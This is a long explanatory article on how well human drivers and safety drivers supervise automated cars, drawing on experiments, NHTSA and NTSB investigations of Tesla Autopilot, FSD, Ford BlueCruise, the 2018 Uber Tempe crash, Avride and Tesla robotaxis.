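Many owners of systems that require hands on the wheel also thought they could let go for extended periods. Owners gave these answers at a screen, so the answers do not show how often they let go on the road, or whether they would correct themselves once the car began to drift.

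Reading the manual does not always prevent a capability error. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the Ford cars that the NTSB examined does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to keep the cars from braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual gives general warnings about cruise control but does not mention this limit. A driver whose car has braked for stopped traffic at 60 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70 mph.

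Accident reports rarely establish what a driver believed. A car's records may show which functions were on and where the driver was looking, but not whether the driver expected the car to brake. According to ETSC's *Collisions involving “Autopilot”-style driver assistance systems* (2019), the Dutch Safety Board investigated several crashes involving driver assistance and listed overestimation and misunderstanding among the problems. In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes it investigated, the NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance rather than mode confusion.

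### Fewer modes, better displays and plainer names

Sarter and Woods' most direct remedy was to reduce the number and complexity of modes. A car with only manual driving and Level 3 would give its driver a simpler choice, because no mode would steer while the driver still had to watch the road. The Feldhütter experiment supports having fewer levels, but manufacturers want to sell several functions. Mohammad and colleagues also consider strict limits impractical because regulations and designs vary so much. A more modest step is to make every takeover request end in the same mode. Drivers would still have to learn the rule, since some expect manual driving after a request and others expect Level 2.

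Better displays can correct some beliefs. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control*, showed 1,080 people with experience of Level 2 one of 45 dashboard images each. They asked who was controlling the speed and who was steering, with five answers ranging from entirely the car to entirely the driver. Different graphics for cruise control and lane keeping had no significant effect on the answers. The researchers also asked whether drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time:

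| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Symbol of hands on a wheel, with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |
| Symbol only | 87.8% |
| Neither | 82.5% |

Showing the symbol and words together cut wrong or unsure answers by about two thirds compared with showing neither. But everyone had read in the survey's introduction that they must keep their hands on the wheel, so the 82.5% is probably higher than it would be among owners who had not just read the rule. Drivers who know the rule also don't always follow it. In the Gothenburg study, five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel, or tested doing so, despite the instructions.

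A display on the road must also attract the driver's attention when something changes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends keeping the current mode permanently visible and clearly signalling every change. However, drivers in the 2020 Tesla study missed an accidental switch-off even when a sound accompanied the visual signal.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested different displays with 48 people who faced silent failures in a driving simulator. Showing what the car had perceived improved their awareness of the situation, and people with better awareness took over earlier and more successfully. Displays that included the car's planned manoeuvres raised only their trust. Drivers who see the car's plan on the screen may be less inclined to question it, even when the car has based it on a perception error.

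A confirmed handover would prevent some state errors, because the car would keep driving until the driver accepted control. Sarter and Woods discussed a stricter version for cockpits, in which every human and machine on the team must agree to an input before it takes effect. They objected that so much checking could defeat the purpose of automation. In a car, confirmation works for a planned motorway exit but not when the lane markings vanish, because the car has then already lost the information it needs to keep steering. The car could slow down as well as sound an alert. This would restore the clue that drivers seem to notice, but braking too sharply would endanger the traffic behind.

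Regulators could test such designs before a car goes on sale. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) note in *Who is driving?* that the approval process for new models does not yet seriously consider how well drivers and systems interact. Confusion is difficult to measure because a slow response may also come from tiredness or inattention. Van der Ploeg and colleagues recommend combining methods, such as asking drivers what they think the car is doing and recording where they look.

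Plainer product names might reduce capability and responsibility errors, and Mohammad and colleagues favour names that do not mislead. But Mueller and colleagues found that most owners thought lane centring stayed on while they steered, whether they had Autopilot, Super Cruise, BlueCruise or ProPILOT Assist. A name alone is unlikely to explain such a widespread belief, and none of these names describes what happens when the driver turns the wheel. To find out whether names affect driving, researchers would have to give the same system different names and observe when drivers let go of the wheel.

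## Drivers supervising consumer cars on public roads

Owners of cars with supervised automation do the same job as the volunteers in those experiments, but for months at a time and with no researcher on board to correct them. The evidence on how well they do it appears to conflict. Researchers who filmed Tesla owners found no case of a driver missing a difficult situation, but government investigators who reviewed Tesla crashes found that some drivers did little or nothing about obstacles they could have seen for more than five seconds.

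### How researchers study everyday driving

In a naturalistic study, researchers put cameras and data recorders in people's cars and have them drive as usual. The cameras film the driver and the road, while the recorders store the car's speed, steering and automation status. There is too much footage to watch in full, so the researchers select moments, such as each time the automation switches off, and classify what the driver was doing. The failures they find depend on how they select those moments.

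Crash reviews work backwards from a collision. Investigators use video and the car's data logs to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard, and compare this with when the driver braked or steered. In the United States, many of the cases come from reports required by a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to the NTSB, manufacturers must report a crash that happened within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved.

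### The case that drivers stay alert

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT made the strongest case for drivers in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged and looked for "tricky situations", meaning ones that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people annotated each situation until they agreed, which left 8,729. A summary on the technology site Slashdot by Rei, in *MIT Study*, gives a slightly lower count of 8,682 and reports how the drivers responded:

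| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Acted before the situation developed | 90.6% |
| Responded promptly once it had developed | 4.5% |
| Other | 4.9% |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% |

With no misses in that many situations, the usual 95% upper limit on the true share missed is about 1 in 2,900. That record is far better than in any experiment with unannounced failures.

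The researchers called this ability "functional vigilance". According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the term covers both detecting critical signals and judging when and where to switch from driving by hand to supervising the automation. A driver who always steers through an awkward junction by hand and switches Autopilot on only afterwards is showing this judgement. It protects drivers from failures they can predict from the place or the traffic, but helps less with failures that could happen anywhere.

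The method also biases the results in the drivers' favour, because the researchers looked for tricky situations only where Autopilot had disengaged, and a driver who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to disengage it. If a car drifts over a lane marking while its owner reads a message, then steers itself back, the driver has missed a silent failure, but the researchers have no disengagement to annotate.

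Difficult situations were also common. Rei's summary gives a total of 323,384 miles, of which 34.8%, or about 112,500, were on Autopilot. Drivers therefore met one tricky situation every 13 miles on Autopilot, or every 13 minutes at 60 mph. Facing them that often gave owners plenty of practice and good reason to keep watching, as Koopman and Osyk argue about safety drivers in early test vehicles. Their record does not show what they would do in a car that went a year without trouble.

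The sample is also too small to include many dangerous silent failures. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one in every 10,000 hours, the chance of finding at least one in 112,500 miles at 60 mph is about one in six. The owners knew a camera was filming them, which may have made them more careful.

### Where drivers look

Later studies measured where drivers looked, whether or not anything difficult was happening. The NTSB summarises several of them in its report on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Gaspar and Carney (2019), and Morando and colleagues at MIT (2021), found that drivers using Level 2 automation looked away from the road for longer at a time than when driving by hand, and that their longest glances were also longer. Reagan and colleagues at the IIHS found that drivers also spent more time handling phones and in-car screens. The institute's work suggests this distraction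 grows as people get used to the automation.

These findings are compatible with Fridman's. A driver can look at a phone on an empty stretch and still look up before the next junction, but the automation can just as well fail silently on the empty stretch. People also tend to switch the automation on where driving is easy, and they may look away more there even when driving manually, so the automation may not explain the whole difference.

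People respond more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually and occasionally met a hazard about 2.5 seconds from impact, just as they looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and sometimes crashed. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 16 metres in that extra half-second.

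In a 2024 IIHS study, which the NTSB also describes, Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often. Distraction may have offset any safety benefit from automatic steering, or the benefit may have been very small. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

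### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped on or beside the road. According to Fortune (2022), an early finding was that many of the Tesla drivers had their hands on the wheel, as required, but took no action to avoid the crash. Drivers on Volvo's test track had similarly hit the object despite having their hands on the wheel. In the Tesla crashes with video, the drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

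NHTSA expanded the inquiry in June 2022 under the number EA22-002, and by the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), explains that investigators excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Another 145 cars left the road where grip was poor, and 111 left it after the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident.

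For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

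Over half the drivers therefore had at least five seconds, which is usually enough to brake or steer. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In most of these crashes, then, the difficulty was that drivers did not recognise in time that they needed to take over, rather than that they needed longer to do so.

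The investigators looked only at drivers who had crashed, so these percentages do not show how often drivers miss a visible hazard. People driving by hand also run into things in plain view, and the review had no comparison group of such crashes. Knowing where a hazard was also makes it easier to say when it became visible. A dark vehicle 200 metres ahead at night may be visible for several seconds before anyone could tell that it has stopped.

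The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs are evidence that mode confusion causes harm on the road, although the small road trials had not found such harm. Turning the wheel too hard switched off the automated steering but not the cruise control. The investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autopilot. They inferred the confusion from the cars' data, so some drivers may have known that the automated steering was off but been looking elsewhere.

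NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with controls that encouraged drivers to trust the car. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier.

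In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in the United States, about two million, to change their software. The recall notice, which Teslarati quotes, described extra checks on the driver away from controlled-access highways and near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to automatic steering.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether this remedy worked. Quartz reported that some updated cars had crashed and that the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Those crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every crash, but finding out whether it reduced them would require comparing the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. The track experiments give some reason to doubt that it did, since reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but more than a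 quarter of the drivers still hit the object.

### Fog, glare and missing warnings

The Autopilot inquiry was mainly about whether drivers were watching. A second NHTSA inquiry concerns *d* in the earlier formula, the share of dangerous perception errors that the system announces. It covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that steers on city streets as well as motorways but is still Level 2. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or dust can degrade the cameras' view, so Tesla built a system meant to detect this and alert the driver.

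NHTSA began the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions impairing its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some further crashes revealed by Tesla's replies, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

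An alert just before impact is little better for the driver than no alert, so these were in effect silent failures, even though the car had a system designed to announce them. Tesla has since developed an update that, by its own analysis, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. With so few cases, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there were probably more than nine.

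In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA suspects that the drivers were unaware that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. The agency asked why Tesla changed its alert for degraded cameras from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. In the takeover experiments, people responded more than a second faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a yellow message.

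Tesla may have had a reason to make the alert less intrusive. Drivers will learn to ignore a system that warns of every patch of glare, a trade-off that signal detection theory predicts. The agency also asked Tesla what it had changed to reduce false detections in poor visibility and whether those changes affected real detections.

The letter also lists public statements that might mislead drivers. When a user asked on X whether it was now possible to text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla had until 12 August to answer the agency's questions. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

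Human fallback is difficult in poor visibility even if the driver is watching, because fog and low sun impair people's eyes as well as cameras. The share of silent failures that drivers catch, *w*, is therefore likely to be lower than usual in the conditions where this kind of failure occurs. An early warning would help, since a driver could slow down before the view got worse.

### The BlueCruise crashes

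The NTSB had unusually detailed data on two drivers in its BlueCruise investigation. Both were using the hands-free mode in Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024 when they hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked before the two crashes, which killed three people.

The first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, is the clearer evidence about supervision. The driver was sober, had owned the car from new and seemed to understand BlueCruise. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. A driver some way ahead of him saw it and changed lanes. He was looking for directions to a charging station, and a camera on the steering column recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

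| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout these five seconds. It was designed to alert a driver who looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It had alerted him twice in the previous half-minute, most recently eight seconds before the crash. He had evidently looked up each time and then gone back to the screen.

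Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, has a stricter test. A car must detect when its driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks would have reset it. A stricter monitor would have detected his inattention more reliably, but it would still have had to get him to look up long enough to realise that the car ahead was not moving.

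In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver's gaze was towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone. The camera had photographed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and when investigators had someone hold a phone there, the system classified the person as watching the road. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Someone in that state might well have crashed without any automation, so her case is weaker evidence of how people in general supervise it.

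The NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short distractions over time and distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone. It also wanted automatic emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Emergency braking might not have prevented these crashes, since Ford told investigators that it would not expect systems of that generation to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night. CBT News reports that the board believed an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes either.

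Ford told KVIA that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Both statements can be true, because the system was working as designed, and that design relied largely on the driver to avoid stationary vehicles when travelling at motorway speed.

### Cars whose drivers may look away

There is much less evidence about conditional automation on public roads, because few people have been able to buy it. Honda leased a hundred cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, for use at up to 60 km/h, and reportedly paused it in early 2026. Other manufacturers still plan to enter the market, and Ford's first "eyes-off" system is due in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

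Even a perfect record in traffic jams would be little evidence of how well drivers serve as a fallback. At 60 km/h, a car braking gently at 4 metres per second squared stops in 35 metres, well within the range of its sensors, so it can protect its occupants from most obstacles ahead even if the driver does not look up. The driver matters more at 130 km/h, where the same braking takes 163 metres. To judge how dependable drivers are at that speed, outsiders would need to know how many urgent takeover requests the cars had issued and what share of those requests drivers had answered in time.

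### Why nobody can count the rescues

Crash files contain only the silent failures that drivers missed, so nobody can calculate *w* from them. The Autopilot review, for example, included 211 frontal crashes. Its crash files would look the same whether drivers had prevented 1,900 similar crashes, catching 90% of the failures, or 210,000, catching 99.9%.

The MIT study's thousands of successful responses cannot fill the gap, because they came from different miles and mostly from milder situations. A driver who takes over before a confusing junction, for example, may not have prevented a crash.

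Crash counts are incomplete because manufacturers don't learn of every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB made enquiries. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers, while Ford reported 35. Much of that difference is probably due to how the companies find out about crashes, since most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars sent automatically. Tesla also misses some crashes, because it mainly receives data on those severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that airbags open in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

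Raw totals can therefore mislead. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This was a record, but the total would rise even with unchanged supervision if owners used the systems for more miles. Public files may also omit details that would explain a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash for which Tesla's partly redacted report confirms that the system was on.

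Drivers' accounts of crashes cannot replace the data. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on, but Condon reported that the NTSB found the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Manufacturers are best placed to count how often drivers prevent crashes, because their cars can record when a driver brakes or steers while the automation is on. But most of these interventions don't prevent a crash. In the MIT study, fewer than half of the disengagements involved a tricky situation. To identify the interventions that prevented a crash, a company would have to simulate what the car would have done without them. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help the agency calculate a crash rate. The agency did not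 ask how often drivers had avoided a crash by taking over in fog or glare.

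## Safety drivers in test vehicles and robotaxis

Safety drivers supervise a car much as Tesla and Ford owners do, but an employer can choose them, train them, limit their hours and film them at the wheel. They should therefore be the people most likely to catch silent failures, but a trained safety driver was at the wheel when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into 16 crashes that happened with an operator in the driver's seat.

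### The case for professionals

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, has published a voluntary practice for preparing safety drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends choosing people with at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic violations in the past three years and a clean drug test. They should be interested in new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and should expect the car to fail.

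Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where trainees practise evasive manoeuvres. Instructors then stage failures by putting the car into situations it cannot handle, or running it with a degraded system, so that the trainee has to take over. Trainees must pass written and track tests before they supervise a car on public roads, at first alongside experienced staff. Refresher courses repeat the staged failures. Practising with staged failures has the best experimental support of any part of the programme, although practice on one kind of failure may not help with another.

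AVSC recommends that drivers on the road take a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, and it bans personal phones. A monitoring system should warn drivers who stop paying attention, or at least record them for later review. AVSC acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for this job. It refers companies to the rules for other transport workers, which range from eight hours of flying for some pilots to twelve hours on duty for train crews.

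AVSC also recommends a crew of two, but only for early testing. This is odd, because it warns that staying vigilant gets harder as the technology improves and failures become rarer. A company that follows the advice could remove the second person just when the first most needs help. If two people each independently missed 40% of silent failures (an illustrative figure), only 16% of failures would be missed by both. The real gain is probably smaller, because each may rely on the other, and a passenger who spots a hazard still has to get the driver to act.

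The industry has adopted the practice to some extent. SAE (2020) added it to its guidance for road tests. According to AVSC, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of Argo AI, a self-driving developer, in 2021. An audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but not what share of silent failures its drivers catch.

### What disengagement reports leave out

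California has required companies that test automated cars there to report disengagements. Its rules define a disengagement as switching off the automation because the technology has failed or because the driver must take over immediately for safety. AVSC avoids the word because people also use it for routine switch-offs, such as when a driver takes a break. Companies may therefore differ in what they count as a disengagement.

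Some reports also contain response times. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers in 2019 and found mean takeover times of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the company. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the average of 2.72 seconds across published experiments. The overall mean can be that low only if the slowest company contributed at most about 14% of the cases, so it mostly reflects the companies with the fastest times.

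Safety drivers are probably quicker than people who have been reading or watching a film, because they are supposed to be watching the road with their hands near the wheel. But these averages, like those from simulators, leave out cases in which no one took over. If safety drivers responded to 60 of 100 failures in 1.14 seconds on average and missed the other 40, the reported mean would still be 1.14 seconds. A missed failure that does no harm may leave no record, and one that ends in a collision appears in a crash report instead.

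The number of disengagements is just as hard to interpret. A low count may mean that the car rarely fails, that the driver rarely notices when it does, or that the company has told its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

Takeover times can also make a bad response look good. In the Tempe crash, the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert. That is shorter than the average takeover time at any of the four companies.

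### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own automated driving system approached at about 44 mph, hit her and killed her. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

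| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
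| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The safety driver starts to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. The failure was silent because the system reported no fault during the trip.

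When the software finally predicted a collision, the car did not brake, because Uber had designed the system to wait one second whenever a hazard called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the driver. After the delay, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

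Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. With that system off, the safety driver was the only protection against errors by Uber's software.

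The safety driver was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. This estimate may be too low. Investigators allowed 2.1 seconds for stopping, but at the braking rate the police measured, the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at a steady 44 mph. The driver could therefore have started braking about a second later than the investigators assumed.

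Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same safety driver that it was switching off, and she took control within three seconds. She therefore handled a failure that came with an alert, but later on the same trip missed one that came without. The first failure was probably much less urgent, and a single case proves little, but her responses fit the difference between *r* and *w*.

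The NTSB found that the safety driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency. Although she had broken a clear rule, the NTSB also described people as "very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. A decline in vigilance during the drive is a poor explanation, since she had put the phone in place before the trip began. Trust built up over months is more plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. A break after every two hours of driving would probably have made no difference, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, even though her shift had begun nearly two and a half hours before the crash.

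### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one at the wheel and one logging events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simple enough for the driver to do alone, which freed staff to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB concluded that this change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard. It is uncertain how many hazards a second person with a laptop would have noticed. But a colleague's presence also reminds the driver of the job, and few drivers would watch television with a colleague beside them.

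Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Because Uber checked so rarely, the number of other drivers who broke the rules is unknown. Investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed any video of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. According to the NTSB, Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

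When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A camera system now sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own braking, and made the software keep its record of an object's movements when the object's label changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg, which suggests that it would have saved her even with the same distracted driver.

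### Avride's crashes with a driver aboard

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), an operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects that partly blocked their lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. Avride had about 200 cars, some of which carried paying passengers through Uber's app.

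In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), says the system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", which left the operator too little time to prevent a collision. Suppose two cars 1.9 metres wide are centred in adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, so they are 1.6 metres apart, and one moves sideways towards the other at 1 metre per second. They touch after 1.6 seconds. An operator who responds in 1.14 seconds has less than half a second left to correct the car's path, so even a fully attentive driver may fail to prevent the collision.

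That explanation does not cover every crash, because a driver who is watching the road should often have more time to react to a stopped vehicle or an object in the lane. NHTSA did not report in its summary where the operators were looking, so it is unclear whether they were distracted, were waiting for the car to respond or had too little time to react.

Not every crash with a safety driver aboard is a failure of supervision. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Avride's account of a collision in which Avride's car had stopped and its safety driver sounded the horn, but the car in front kept reversing and hit it. NHTSA did not list that report among those that prompted its investigation.

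Avride corrected the lane-change fault with three software updates between January and March 2026. In July it began adding a collision warning for the operator, which would alert them to some failures that previously gave no warning. It will help only if the software detects a conflict it missed when planning the manoeuvre, and does so early enough for the operator to act.

### Tesla removes its monitors

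Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). The company started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), Motorhead, a critical commentator, counted 19 crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without in the federal reports up to September. Two of the 19 caused injuries.

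These totals do not show whether the monitors made the cars safer. Motorhead reports that the driverless cars drove nearly 2 million miles, which works out to roughly one crash every 80,000 miles, but it gives no distance for the cars with monitors. Those cars would have crashed more often than the driverless ones if they had driven 1 million miles, but about half as often if they had driven 3 million. The two groups may also have driven on different roads with different software, and other drivers probably caused some of the crashes.

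Tesla has since introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal for a passenger to use. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported a federal inquiry into it in September. Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The two crashes with reported injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a test driver aboard, and four others happened on driverless trips at about 8 km/h or less, as Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports. Companies tend to put people in the cars for the riskier tests, and faster crashes do more harm, so this pattern does not mean that test drivers cause injuries.

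Federal crash reports record the type of operator, whether the automation was on and how badly anyone was hurt, as Platform Aeronaut's copies show, but not how far a company's fleet has driven under supervision. Avride says its incidents have become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, but no one can check this from the crash reports alone. California's reports include test mileage, but not for Texas.

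### Deciding when to remove the supervisor

Professional supervision reduces the problem of silent failures but does not eliminate it. An employer can ban phones, enforce breaks and stage failures in training, none of which a car maker can easily do with its customers. But an employer cannot give a driver more time to react when a car swerves without warning. Failures on the road also become rarer as the vehicle improves, which makes supervision harder even for trained drivers, as Koopman and Osyk argue.

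A company therefore has reason to remove the safety driver eventually, but supervised driving is poor evidence of when to do so, because a supervised fleet's crash rate depends on both the car and the safety driver. The table shows three fleets with the same crash rate under supervision. The figures are illustrative and assume that every failure the safety driver misses causes a crash.

| Dangerous failures per million miles | Share the safety driver catches | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without |
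|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |

The better safety drivers are at preventing crashes, the safer the car looks in the crash record. To tell whether a low crash rate is due to the car or its safety drivers, a company has to examine every intervention and work out whether the car would have crashed without it. It can replay the car's sensor data in a simulator, but the result depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. The replay may also leave out an object that the sensors missed.

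When a safety driver intervenes early, the company has to guess what the car would have done. Waiting to see whether the car copes can provide clearer evidence, but it leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had mislabelled something.

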